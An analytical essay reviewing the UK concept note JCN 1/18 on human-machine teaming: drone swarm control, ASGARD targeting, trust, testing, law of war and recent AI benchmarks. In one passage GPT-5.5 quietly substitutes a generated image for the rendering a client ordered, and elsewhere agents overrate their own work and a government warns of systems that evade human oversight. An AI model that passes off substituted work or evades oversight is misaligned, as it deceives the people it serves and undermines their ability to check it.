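DCDC also cites a 2003 paper by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens for the finding that, as the number of machines per operator rises, trust in the whole system falls quickly if the automation becomes less reliable (4.18). Operators who lack trust have more work to do. In the example above, an operator who stops trusting the drones might check each one after 20 seconds instead of 40. The fan-out would drop from five to three, although the drones could still fly alone for as long as before. DCDC applies the finding to large masses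 of machines, which is a big step from the evidence. A related 2003 report by Wickens, Dixon and Chang, *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, concerned two drones.

DCDC also writes in the box that "trials have demonstrated" that one person can control 80 or more drones if the swarm appears to the operator as a single entity. It cites a book chapter, *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006), which it dates to 2004. The chapter concerns wide area search munitions, a cross between a drone and a missile. These weapons were still in development at the time, so the 80 drones were probably simulated. DCDC does not make this clear, or say what the operators had to do or how well they did it.

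One person could plausibly direct a large number of machines on some tasks, because the operator's work does not always grow with the size of the swarm. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Giving a single instruction to search a field takes the same effort for eight drones as for eighty. Choosing a route for each drone takes ten times as much effort for eighty drones as for eight. If the drones also depend on one another, the effort can grow faster than their number.

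Experiments with less automated machines produced much lower limits. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, report that people who directed search-and-rescue robots by setting waypoints were at or over their limit with 12. The researchers then gave pairs of operators 24 robots. Some pairs took 12 each, and others shared all 24. The pairs that divided the robots searched slightly more ground but found no more victims. This is weak evidence against DCDC's proposal for a shared pool of machines (4.12), at least when all the operators are doing the same job and none has a much better view than the others.

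Later swarms reached the scale that DCDC described. *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), from the American think tank CNAS, mentions a Harvard swarm of over a thousand robots, but these were simple machines that moved into formations. A more relevant test came in November 2021, in the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, when one person directed more than 100 real drones and ground robots in a mock town. But an exercise cannot show how that person would manage against an enemy jamming the radio links.

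Civil aviation researchers were more cautious that year. ASSURE (2021), a report for American regulators on one person supervising several drones, used computer models of human performance to identify factors to examine in future tests with people.

An operator who treats a swarm as one entity doesn't have to instruct each machine separately, but the machines still break down individually. If each has a 1% chance per hour of needing help, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* machines needs help within the hour is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

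| | 5 machines | 80 machines |
|---|---|---|
| At least one needs help within an hour | 4.9% | 55% |
| At least two need help within an hour | 0.1% | 19% |
| At least one needs help within six hours | 26% | 99% |

Each machine in the swarm of 80 would have to be about 16 times as reliable to keep the hourly figure at 4.9%. A force can relax this requirement somewhat by letting the swarm abandon a faulty drone, which is reasonable for a cheap camera drone but not for one carrying a warhead. If the machines share the same software, a fault in it or a new kind of jamming could also affect all 80 at once, and the operator would then have to deal with many separate problems.

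### How much faster ASGARD is

The British Army has since built ASGARD, a digital network that links sensors to weapons. It allows a partial check on DCDC's expectations. According to Janes, ASGARD's AI helps identify and prioritise targets found by a drone, a radar or a person, then suggests weapons to destroy them. The Army tested a prototype in Estonia in May 2025, during NATO's Exercise Hedgehog.

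Officials describe a very large gain in speed. "What took hours, now takes minutes," General Walker said, Breaking Defense reports. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, makes the same claim about battlefield decisions. According to Janes, a senior officer on the project told reporters that the digital targeting chain had taken "hours or even days" and now took "seconds or minutes".

Cutting the process from two hours to two minutes would make it 60 times faster, and cutting it to ten seconds would make it 720 times faster. The officials gave no measured average and did not say how many of the targets were correct. Their claims support DCDC's forecast that machines would raise tempo, but they are weak evidence of how much.

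ASGARD also changes what the person decides. In the sequence Janes describes, the system identifies a target and matches a weapon to it before the decision to strike, so the person starts with a recommendation. DCDC warned that AI might filter information until only one choice looked rational, creating "the illusion of a human made decision" (4.19). An officer with only a few seconds could probably do little more than accept or refuse the recommendation, whereas several minutes would leave time to ask for another picture of the target.

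The pressure for speed is likely to grow. The Army is aiming for a tenfold increase in lethality over ten years, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. The defence trade fair DSEI reports that the next phase of ASGARD will involve more autonomy and AI. The Army could show whether its officers still add anything at that speed by publishing how often they reject the system's suggestions and how often they are right to.

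## Trust, law and adversaries who accept more risk

DCDC treats trust as a limit on military power. It writes in 4.16 that the use of robots and AI will depend on "what actors trust their machines to do" as well as on what the machines can do. If a commander will not let a drone find and attack a launcher by itself, its ability to do so is no help. An officer can also trust a system too much, though one who rarely rejects its suggestions may simply have a very good system.

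Trust can also make a machine more useful. In the closing deductions (paragraph 6), DCDC says that a force needs less of a digital link to AI it trusts. If an enemy jams the radio, a trusted drone can carry on with its task instead of having to come home.

### Where trust comes from

DCDC lists four influences on trust (4.17):

- *Mechanical understanding.* People are more comfortable with a system when they know how it works.
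- *Predictability.* They have more confidence in a system if they can anticipate what it will do, including when it meets faults or bad data.
- *Familiarity.* They trust what they have often seen working, because trust is "emotional as well as intellectual".
- *Context.* They trust the same system more in some conditions than in others, just as drivers take more care on icy roads.

People can trust a machine for these reasons even when it doesn't deserve their trust. A crew that watched a program identify 500 vehicles correctly in open desert would probably grow more confident each time, but would learn little about how the program would do in a city. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI, told a House of Lords committee in May 2023 that drone pilots come to rely on the machine when risks are low and are then unprepared when a high-risk situation arises.

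More capable AI may be harder to understand, since many advanced techniques cannot explain their decisions (2.2). A force may have to choose between a simple system that its operators understand and a more accurate one that they don't, and DCDC does not suggest how.

At the same session as Ramchurn, the Dutch researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen proposed aiming for "calibrated trust", in which people know what the machine can and cannot do. He wanted a machine to signal to its operators when it is uncertain or facing something new. This is a better aim than simply increasing trust, which would help people use good machines but also leave bad ones unchecked. Like automatic alerts, however, the approach works only if the machine can detect that it is in difficulty.

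Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer working for Fujitsu, doubted that trust was the right word. In the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), a transcript of the committee's April session, he argued that commanders mostly "train, parametrise, validate and verify" before they delegate. He argued that they could set limits and check performance in the same way with machines.

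### What testers would have to show

DCDC calls this checking assurance and expects it to hold back the full use of AI (chapter 2, deductions). Military equipment will increasingly contain AI whose behaviour is very hard to guarantee, so DCDC considers it risky to buy components from abroad (1.16). It wants Britain either to build up its own industry or to be able to check what it buys against clear standards. It also asks for effective tests, control over how systems adapt and an understanding of common AI errors (4.19). It doesn't say how much testing would be enough or what error rate a force should accept.

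In footnote 15, DCDC also confuses sensitivity with non-determinism, and the two problems need different tests. It defines non-deterministic systems as those in which very small changes to the input can produce very large changes in the output, which is sensitivity. A system is non-deterministic if the same input, from the same starting state, can produce different outputs. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, used the normal meaning when he told the House of Lords committee that such a technology may not give the same answer to the same question two days in a row.

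The panda classifier is extremely sensitive to small changes in its input, but it can still be deterministic. With its parameters fixed, it can label the same picture "panda" every time and still give a different label when someone alters the pixels slightly. A route planner that chooses at random between two equally short roads is non-deterministic, even if small changes to the map hardly affect it.

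DCDC comes closer to the normal meaning of "deterministic" in 2.2, where it describes deterministic systems as "if X happens, they do Y". In 4.5 it calls reading a road scene "non-deterministic analysis", apparently meaning that the scene is ambiguous.

| Problem | What can go wrong | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A slightly different input produces a very different output | Try many small variations of each input |
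| Non-determinism | The same input produces different outputs | Repeat the same input many times |
| Learning during use | The system changes after its tests | Test it again after it has learned |

Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons, gave the House of Lords committee an example of the problem with weapons that learn. A commander launches two identical weapons. By the next day, the commander no longer knows exactly what either will do, because they have had different experiences and one may have missed a software update while it was behind a hill.

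It takes many trials to show by repeated testing that a system rarely fails. If a system fails at random an average of once in every 1,000 uses, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 trials that is about 37%, so a perfect record would be weak evidence that the system fails less often than once in 1,000 uses. The chance falls to 5% only after about 3,000 trials.

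Even 3,000 trials are useful only if they resemble the conditions of the war. Durrant-Whyte, the former Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that no amount of testing can guarantee that code will always work, because the number of possible cases is infinite. He thought the long-term answer was to prove mathematically that an algorithm does "only this and no more", but said this would not happen soon. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the machine must do, which engineers can write for "never leave this area" but would struggle to write for "never attack a civilian".

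Enemies can exploit a weapon's behaviour even after testers have approved it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told the House of Lords committee about US marines in Afghanistan who were about to shoot a group of insurgents in an alley. The marines saw that the men were carrying a coffin, lowered their guns and let them pass. Sharkey pointed out that if designers trained a weapon to spare people with coffins, all insurgents would carry them.

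### What DCDC says about adversaries

DCDC writes much less about whether an enemy would want the same proof. The foreword refers to "a race with our adversaries", and footnote 5 mentions states with legal rights to companies' technology. In paragraph 2.19, DCDC expects a black market in stolen AI, which would shorten any country's lead. These passages concern access to technology, and a state could steal an excellent algorithm and still test it for years. Paragraph 3.12 links the use of AI to the commander's "risk appetite", but it doesn't compare British commanders with those of other countries, and DCDC never writes that Russia or China would accept more risk.

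JCN 1/18 comes closest to a real case with the American underwater drone that the Chinese navy took from the sea and returned five days later (4.8). DCDC thinks China probably treated it differently from a crewed warship because the drone's status in international law was uncertain. If so, an adversary may take risks against machines that it would not take against people, however much it trusts its own machines. DCDC also expects modified civilian drones to make attacks harder to attribute, which would help anyone trying to foster disorder (2.27).

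In paragraph 4.20, DCDC judges that law and policy are "unlikely to cede an opponent's military advantage in the near term". The stray apostrophe obscures the meaning, but the version in the closing deductions shows that DCDC does not expect legal limits to give an opponent an advantage soon. DCDC gives no reason for this judgement and does not say how long the near term is.

The argument about the best team has a gap. If forces use machines only as far as they trust them, a force that demands less evidence can use the same machines sooner. DCDC writes that the advantages of acting first "may be considerable" (3.14), so the better team could lose before it has finished testing its machines.

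### Whether it pays to trust sooner

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, told the House of Lords committee that the public would probably hold machines to a higher standard than people. But he expected weapons to face less exacting standards than driverless cars or medical systems because of a *security dilemma*, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, so that both feel pressed to go further.

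Dear illustrated the disadvantage of caution with an example from finance, where a safeguard that delays trades by one millisecond is said to cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An army that accepts a delay for the sake of safety cannot make its enemy do the same. Early users also gain experience. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, told the House of Lords committee that nobody really knows how a system will perform until people use it in the real world.

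The main argument against early use is DCDC's own premise that automated systems fail abruptly. Suppose two equal forces each win half their battles. One then hands more decisions to its machines. This raises its chance of winning to 70%, except in the 5% of battles where something unforeseen makes all its machines fail and it loses. Overall, it still wins 66.5% of its battles (0.95 × 0.70). But over ten battles, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A force that can replace its machines might accept this risk, but one that would lose most of its aircraft, or an ally, might not. The Patriot accidents of 2003 had already shown that misplaced trust can kill allies.

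Acting first may also achieve less than planners hope. The historian Lawrence Freedman told the House of Lords committee that belief in a decisive first blow goes back to the 19th century and keeps returning with new technology. Many people expected a crippling Russian cyberattack when the full invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. Russia tried, but the defenders had prepared and the attack failed. This is one case, involving a different technology, but it is a good reason to doubt that an opponent will be unprepared.

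Early use could start a fight neither side wants. Payne described a RAND war game in which both sides had teams of people and machines. Players did not know how much the other side had delegated to its machines, so they felt they had to strike first, and the crisis escalated quickly. James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, told the House of Lords committee that AI-enabled weapons make accidental escalation more likely, partly because they leave less time to deliberate.

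A cautious force can also make up some of the lost time. Van Diggelen described "prior control", in which people think through possible events before a mission and tell the machine what to do in each, so that it can act at full speed within those instructions. James Black of RAND Europe suggested in the April session that a country unwilling to use swarms should invest in weapons against them instead of lowering its standards. Early trust is therefore most likely to help in narrow, urgent tasks such as shooting down missiles at sea. It is much riskier in a crowded town, where the people giving instructions cannot foresee as much.

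### How much risk adversaries actually accept

Some often-repeated testimony about adversaries concerns other matters. Durrant-Whyte was talking about influencing elections and attacking companies online when he told the House of Lords committee that Britain's adversaries "are not regulated in any way". The defence procurement minister was discussing how quickly Britain buys equipment when he told the committee in September 2023 that adversaries would be "moving at pace".

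Citing open sources, Johnson said that Russia and China seemed to be rapidly adding AI to their nuclear and conventional command systems. His claim does not establish which decisions they let the AI make.

Sharkey told the House of Lords committee that the Russian company Kalashnikov advertised two drones used in Ukraine, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet, as having a system that learns and attacks targets. He said Ukraine's Bayraktar drones were also supposed to have fully autonomous modes. He had not tested these claims, and he said it was very difficult to find out how far China had got with swarms.

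Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a person or a program chooses a drone's targets, because the drone can look the same either way. Van Diggelen said it would be very difficult to prove that an enemy had used a system fully autonomously, since software leaves no traces like those of a chemical weapon. The trend towards autonomy continued. Baroness Helic told the Lords in June 2026 that developers were working on systems that could select and attack targets with less and less human intervention, according to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026). She did not establish which countries had put such systems into service or how much testing those countries had required.

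In the House of Lords' 2024 debate on the committee's report, a committee member described the technical evidence as "extremely diverse in its views on risk and timescale". Drone Wars UK complains in *The arms race towards autonomous weapons* that the April witnesses tended to favour industry. Two of the four worked for technology companies, Palantir and Fujitsu.

This evidence makes it plausible that some adversaries will trust machines sooner, but does not prove it. Willingness to take risks may also depend more on circumstances than on nationality. Payne observed that views formed "in the calm of Westminster" might change in combat, and Freedman pointed to the many mines laid in Ukraine despite years of campaigning against them. A British government losing a war might lower its own standards.

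### Nevada and the danger of early rules

DCDC warns against making law before anyone understands the technology, because the result may be unworkable or open to misuse by others (4.21). Its example is Nevada, which legalised driverless cars on public roads. Legislators first defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted AI for human decision-making. Ordinary cars already did this with crash-avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes, so the law accidentally placed heavy restrictions on their sale. DCDC writes that the law was "swiftly repealed".

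The example shows that a careless definition can do harm, but it is weak evidence against regulating early. Nevada kept regulating driverless cars under a new definition that excluded such driver aids. DCDC could reply that one state can correct its law much more easily than many governments can correct a treaty.

A government minister made a similar argument about weapons in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). The minister said states that ignore international law could use a definition to restrict responsible countries' research, and that a swift treaty would be "a gift to our adversaries".

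Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36, suggested to the House of Lords committee that rules should specify what people must be able to do, so that the rules do not depend on a particular technology. The user of a weapon would have to understand what will make it attack, and be able to limit how long it operates and over what area. Such a rule could cover a drone that hunts for targets over a wide area for hours, without anyone having to define AI. He wanted the rules soon, because it is easier to set limits on a weapon before armed forces adopt it than afterwards.

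Lawmakers may not need an exact definition. Christopher King, of the UN's disarmament office, told the House of Lords committee that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define nuclear weapons, and that this has not affected its enforcement.

Verification is a more serious obstacle than definition. Inspectors can look for uranium plants, but Payne pointed out that AI development needs little more than computers and scientists, and that states have a huge incentive to cheat. A treaty could still set a standard for states willing to follow it, though it would do less to restrain an unwilling adversary.

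### The illusion of a human decision

The law of war places its duties on people, so DCDC's warning about "the illusion of a human made decision" (4.19) matters in law as well as in practice. Suppose software finds a lorry that may be carrying rockets and shows an officer a labelled close-up. The close-up crops out a line of people with buckets, whose presence suggests that the lorry is delivering water. Without them, firing may look like the only sensible choice. The officer is still formally responsible for the decision but has had no fair chance to judge.

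DCDC itself recommends much of the filtering that creates this danger. In 2.12 it imagines commanders using a three-dimensional display that shows "only useful pre-filtered elements" of the incoming data. DCDC is right that commanders could not look at everything, but a safer display would let them see the wider scene and the best evidence against the software's conclusion, though this would take some extra time.

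DCDC also wants ways "to demonstrate meaningful human accountability" but does not describe any. Ramchurn suggested to the House of Lords committee that systems could track where data came from and whether a person or a machine made each decision. If they also recorded what the software had left out, investigators could tell whether the officer had a real choice.

### Whether a state could have to use better weapons

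In paragraph 4.22, DCDC suggests that some highly automated weapons may eventually comply better than people with two principles of the law of war. *Distinction* means attacking fighters and military objects but not civilians. *Proportionality* rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If machines do better on both, DCDC thinks, a state may find it hard to justify not using them.

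Dear made the same case more strongly. He told the House of Lords committee that the ministry should measure people's errors in simulators and in the field, then compare them with machines' errors. If the machine attacked fewer wrong targets and missed fewer real ones, he argued, it would be "unethical not to delegate" to it. He added that a bereaved parent might sue the ministry for leaving the decision to a person.

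It is hard to decide what counts as an error. Moyes pointed out that the law depends on context, as in DCDC's example of the child who has picked up a gun, so a machine could score well at spotting guns and still choose unlawful targets. Proportionality is even harder to score. Payne doubted that anyone could program a machine with the tension between respecting each person's right to life and weighing one number of deaths against another. Computer Weekly's *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session* reports a related warning against confusing the potential benefits of military AI with better compliance with the law.

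Sharkey objected that nobody can guarantee that an autonomous weapon will comply with the law. But no army can guarantee that of its soldiers either, and Black reminded the committee that people get tired, angry and traumatised, and sometimes commit war crimes. A fair comparison would have to hold both to the same standard in conditions like those of the war, which raises the problem of testing again.

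Lawyers face that problem too. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Sharkey called this almost impossible for autonomous weapons. A senior ministry official told the House of Lords committee that Britain would review a weapon again if it taught itself to do something substantially different. That is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the change. A general at the same session said the ministry was looking at ways to check systems in the field but was "probably not there yet".

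Even a machine that outperforms people need not make the decision alone. A force could require the person and the machine to agree before an attack. In this invented example, their errors are independent:

| Who decides | Civilians wrongly attacked | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4% | 10% |
| Machine alone | 2% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 0.08% | 14.5% |

Requiring the human and the machine to agree protects civilians far better than relying on the machine alone, but it lets more threats through and takes longer. The benefit would shrink if the same blurred picture misled both. A state could use these figures to justify keeping a human in the decision for a raid that staff have planned over several days. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away would have no time for a second opinion, and DCDC's suggestion is much harder to argue against in that case.

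## The note's forecasts and its limit to narrow AI

DCDC argues for including people in teams with machines because people can do what machines cannot yet do well, so its argument depends on how capable machines are. It therefore limits the note to the era of narrow AI. It warns that when, or if, artificial general intelligence (AGI) approaches, the note's assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid" (preface, paragraph 5). The note looks ahead to 2035, but AGI could approach before then.

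### What would count as AGI

DCDC defines AGI in the preface as a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, equally well, and in footnote 3 as a machine that can apply its intelligence to any problem without modification. The first definition concerns how well the machine performs and the second how widely, so a machine could meet one without the other. A program that planned supply routes, translated captured letters and wrote software, all about as well as a new recruit, would come close to the second. Whether it came close to the first would depend on the level of human ability DCDC meant.

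The clause takes effect when AGI approaches, so it could apply before anyone has built it. DCDC doesn't say how close AGI must be, or who should decide. It gives no date because it expects AI and robotics to improve exponentially, which makes a timescale "impossible to predict with any confidence" (2.3). Small differences in an exponential rate do soon produce large differences in capability. A capability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but only about 28-fold if it doubles every five months.

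Even without setting a date, DCDC could, for example, have told planners to revisit the note once machines did well at most of the tasks it lists as difficult for them (4.5, 4.6). It comes closest to setting such a test in footnote 45, where it expects machines to approach "critical introspection" of their own assessments only after the era of narrow AI. Planners could watch for that, but DCDC gives them no way to measure it.

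If the clause applied, planners would have to check each deduction again instead of relying on the note. Some deductions would still hold whatever happened to AI. Drones would still be cheap, and people would still lose skills they did not practise.

### Three phases and the battleship

DCDC expects the era of narrow AI to have three overlapping phases, which it calls *augment*, *parallel* and *supersede* (2.3). In the first phase, a tank force might use a few remotely piloted drones as scouts but fight much as before. In the second, loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive onto it, fight alongside the tanks and are as important as them. In the third, swarms destroy so many fuel lorries that the tanks cannot move.

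DCDC calls the loss of the fuel lorries "indirect overmatch". Its example of direct overmatch is an uncrewed combat aircraft that reacts faster than a human pilot, flies for longer and anticipates the pilot's moves. The equipment most at risk is very expensive and held in small numbers, especially if it is also slow, hard to supply or easy to detect from its electronic signals. DCDC expects some, but not all, current equipment to become obsolete.

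The phases follow the history of the battleship (2.4 to 2.6), which DCDC takes largely from T.X. Hammes. Between the world wars, navies spent most of their money on battleships. These almost tripled in displacement, became 50% faster and doubled the range of their main guns, but they still did the same job. Aircraft in 1914 were slow, short-ranged and lightly armed, but a competitive industry, working mostly for civilian customers, improved them rapidly. Aircraft first scouted for the battleships' guns, then fought alongside them, and by 1941 carrier aircraft dominated war at sea.

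This history explains well how a mature weapon can absorb a great deal of money for little gain, but it is less useful for deciding when to stop buying one. An admiral in 1925 could see that aircraft were improving, but not that they would win, and DCDC does not discuss any new weapon that looked as promising and then disappointed. The aircraft also needed carriers, which were large, expensive and few, so the example fits DCDC's later advice to mix "the few and capable and the cheap and many" (closing deductions, paragraph 8) better than it fits outright replacement.

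### Whether the third phase includes people

DCDC expects machines to replace some members of the team even in the era of narrow AI. The uncrewed combat aircraft in 2.3 replaces a pilot as well as an aeroplane, and DCDC expects headquarters to need fewer staff (2.9). It also lists the soldier's part in an urban assault among the last roles that machines will take over (4.7), which implies that they will take over others first. However, DCDC writes of superseding "capabilities", and its examples are mostly platforms. The aircraft that replaced battleships had pilots, so that analogy is no guide to a force without people.

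DCDC imagined a smaller staff that used machines to think better. Knighton (2026), Britain's most senior officer, went further in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*. He described the planning staffs of military headquarters as "people enabled by technology" and said he wanted "technology enabled by people". He planned to begin in the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas, with groups of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. His wording suggests that machines would do most of the planning and people would support them, which would extend the third phase to staff officers.

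### Forecasts that events can check

DCDC expected AI to automate the search for weaknesses in computer networks, so that attackers who knew little about internet security could buy or steal the ability (2.17). It thought this would be "a live issue by 2020 or soon thereafter". It was one by 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the American company Anthropic first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, then offered the public a model of the same class in June. The software developer Simon Willison lists results for GPT-6 Astra, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flawed software, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 42.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym.

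Defenders gained too, as DCDC had said they would need to. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) reports that the government still thought the most advanced AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks.

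DCDC was right that AI would get better at cyberattacks, but the clearest evidence comes about six years after the date it gave. It expected engineers to train AI in tactics on computer strategy games such as StarCraft II, then adapt it for cyberattacks. DCDC made this forecast for the era of narrow AI, but the models that became good at attacking software in 2026 are general-purpose and also write reports, design buildings and solve puzzles.

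DCDC expected that amateurs would become able to forge pictures, sound and video better than the Hollywood effects of 2018, and that forgeries would then make up much of what people see online (2.22). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which describes tests of AI on freelance work, gives a small example of the quality. One client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures taken from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude model and, instead of taking the picture from it, made an attractive one with an image generator. A client would have had to open the 3D file to detect the substitution.

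*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that various actors now use AI in influence operations. That supports DCDC's concern, but it does not show how much online material is forged or how many people it persuades. In DCDC's own example of the damage, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and falsely announced explosions at the White House, and American shares lost nearly $136 billion in two minutes (2.23). The hackers used no forged picture, and their message was presumably convincing because it came from a trusted account.

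DCDC's forecast about drones started from a case that an American general, David Perkins, revealed in March 2017, in which an ally had fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter (2.24). DCDC concluded that cheap systems were changing the economics of war and could overwhelm expensive defences. The wars in Ukraine and Iran support this. Cole and Wilkinson write that far smaller militaries can hold their own with cheap, precise systems that use AI.

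Comparing the prices of the drone and the missile leaves out the damage the drone might do. If it had a 5% chance of destroying a $100 million radar, the expected loss would be $5 million, so it would be worth firing a $3 million missile. The defender's bigger problem is running out of missiles. An attacker could send 50 such quadcopters for $10,000. A battery that fired a missile at each would spend $150 million and might have none left for the next attack. DCDC therefore recommends defences that cost little to use. It mentions lasers, but warns that they need a lot of power, produce heat and must stay on the target for some time (2.28).

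The forecast of "a thriving black market for stolen AI systems" (2.19) is harder to check, because thieves and buyers would both keep quiet. They would have a motive for the trade, because they might be able to run a stolen model without the safeguards on the version sold to the public. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but that Fable, the one on general sale, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

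DCDC was right that access to the best AI would become a matter of national security. Knighton said that the West must control access to its most capable models. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, acknowledged in a written answer the challenges of having a few foreign countries develop most AI (Pollard, 2026, *National Security*). These statements concern who should have access and are not evidence of a black market.

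### Which human strengths still hold

DCDC judged that people were better than machines at understanding context, dealing with ambiguity and new situations, and doing delicate physical work. General-purpose models have since weakened some of these claims much more than others.

The biggest change concerns new situations, where DCDC expected machines to fail (4.6). ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, measures this directly by putting an AI agent into a simple turn-based game without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out both and plan its moves. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

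ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains the two figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. For each level, it calculated the median number of moves among those who finished. With OpenAI's software, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels.

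The gap between the scores led to an argument about whether the higher one was due to the model or to the software around it, called a "harness". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes it to the harness. The dispute bears on footnote 3 because a general intelligence is supposed to need no modification. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the company uses the same two settings in its ordinary products, so they are closer to a general memory aid than to a modification for one kind of puzzle. Even the lower score is well above what DCDC led its readers to expect. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, though on a different set of the games.

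Astra also improvised in a further test, a maze with guards and moving patrols, where it could write and run its own code. It wrote a program to find a way through, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. But the patrols followed fixed rules, whereas a real patrol could change its route if it suspected someone was predicting it. ARC Prize warns that its games do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

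Paid work is a better test of context, because the agent has to work out from a brief and some files what the client would accept. The Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses real freelance projects, from floor plans to advertisements. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well.

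| Date | Best result | About how many of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, high effort) | 41.3% | 99 |

The November figure comes from Anthropic. In July, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised the drafts, and the first revised them until the critic accepted them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project.

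Progress this fast makes it unwise to build a force on the assumption that people will always understand a task better than machines. But the best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her organisation, the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

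The results also cast doubt on DCDC's rule that machines do best at tasks people can codify (4.3). The Center for AI Safety found that models finished some digital art in minutes, although its rules are hard to write down. They could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Tasks that took people longer were no harder for the models overall. A headquarters would therefore have to try AI on each job to find out which ones it can do.

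People were still better at judging whether work was good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about earlier models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted far too many projects, partly because it could not operate the professional software well enough to inspect the work. The agents that did the work also overrated it. Machines in July 2026 therefore still fell short of the critical introspection in footnote 45.

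DCDC worried about systems that break down outside the limits of their design. It did not discuss failures like the bathroom picture, in which GPT-5.5 produced something that looked right but was not what the client had ordered. More capable agents could do worse. The Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that Britain was preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents, and it was considering legal protections against systems that "evade human oversight". Such behaviour is a reason to keep people supervising these systems, but it also makes their job harder, because they can no longer assume that a failing system will show visible signs of failure.

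On this evidence, dexterity has changed least. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index take place entirely on computers, so they don't test whether a machine could open doors, climb ropes and shift rubble like DCDC's soldier (4.7). Anthropic mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for its November models, but a good evaluation result doesn't show that a robot could clear a damaged building. The preface defines AGI by what a brain can do, so a machine could qualify and still be clumsy. Soldiers might then be kept for their manual skills while a machine did more of the thinking, as Sparrow and Henschke predicted.

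### Whether the clause already applies

According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of Astra's 99.9% result. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but disagrees that AGI has arrived. It defines AGI as able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The clause applies as soon as AGI approaches, so nobody has to settle this dispute to invoke it. DCDC's example of narrow AI was facial recognition software. A single model that attacks software, designs floor plans and learns unfamiliar games is much closer to footnote 3 than to that example. Better machines also leave people fewer useful corrections to make, as the override calculation showed.

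The case against invoking the clause is that testers gave these models time, money and a reliable connection, and a unit under fire may have none of these. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first for intelligence but reports that it took nearly four minutes to begin an answer. An average task in the ranking took it 44 minutes and cost $26.54. That would suit a staff with a day to plan an operation, but not a drone team with 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. Faster models exist, but they score lower. A drone that relies on a model in a distant data centre also loses access to it when an enemy jams the radio. Weapons at the front are therefore likely to keep using smaller, more specialised software, with the weaknesses that DCDC described.

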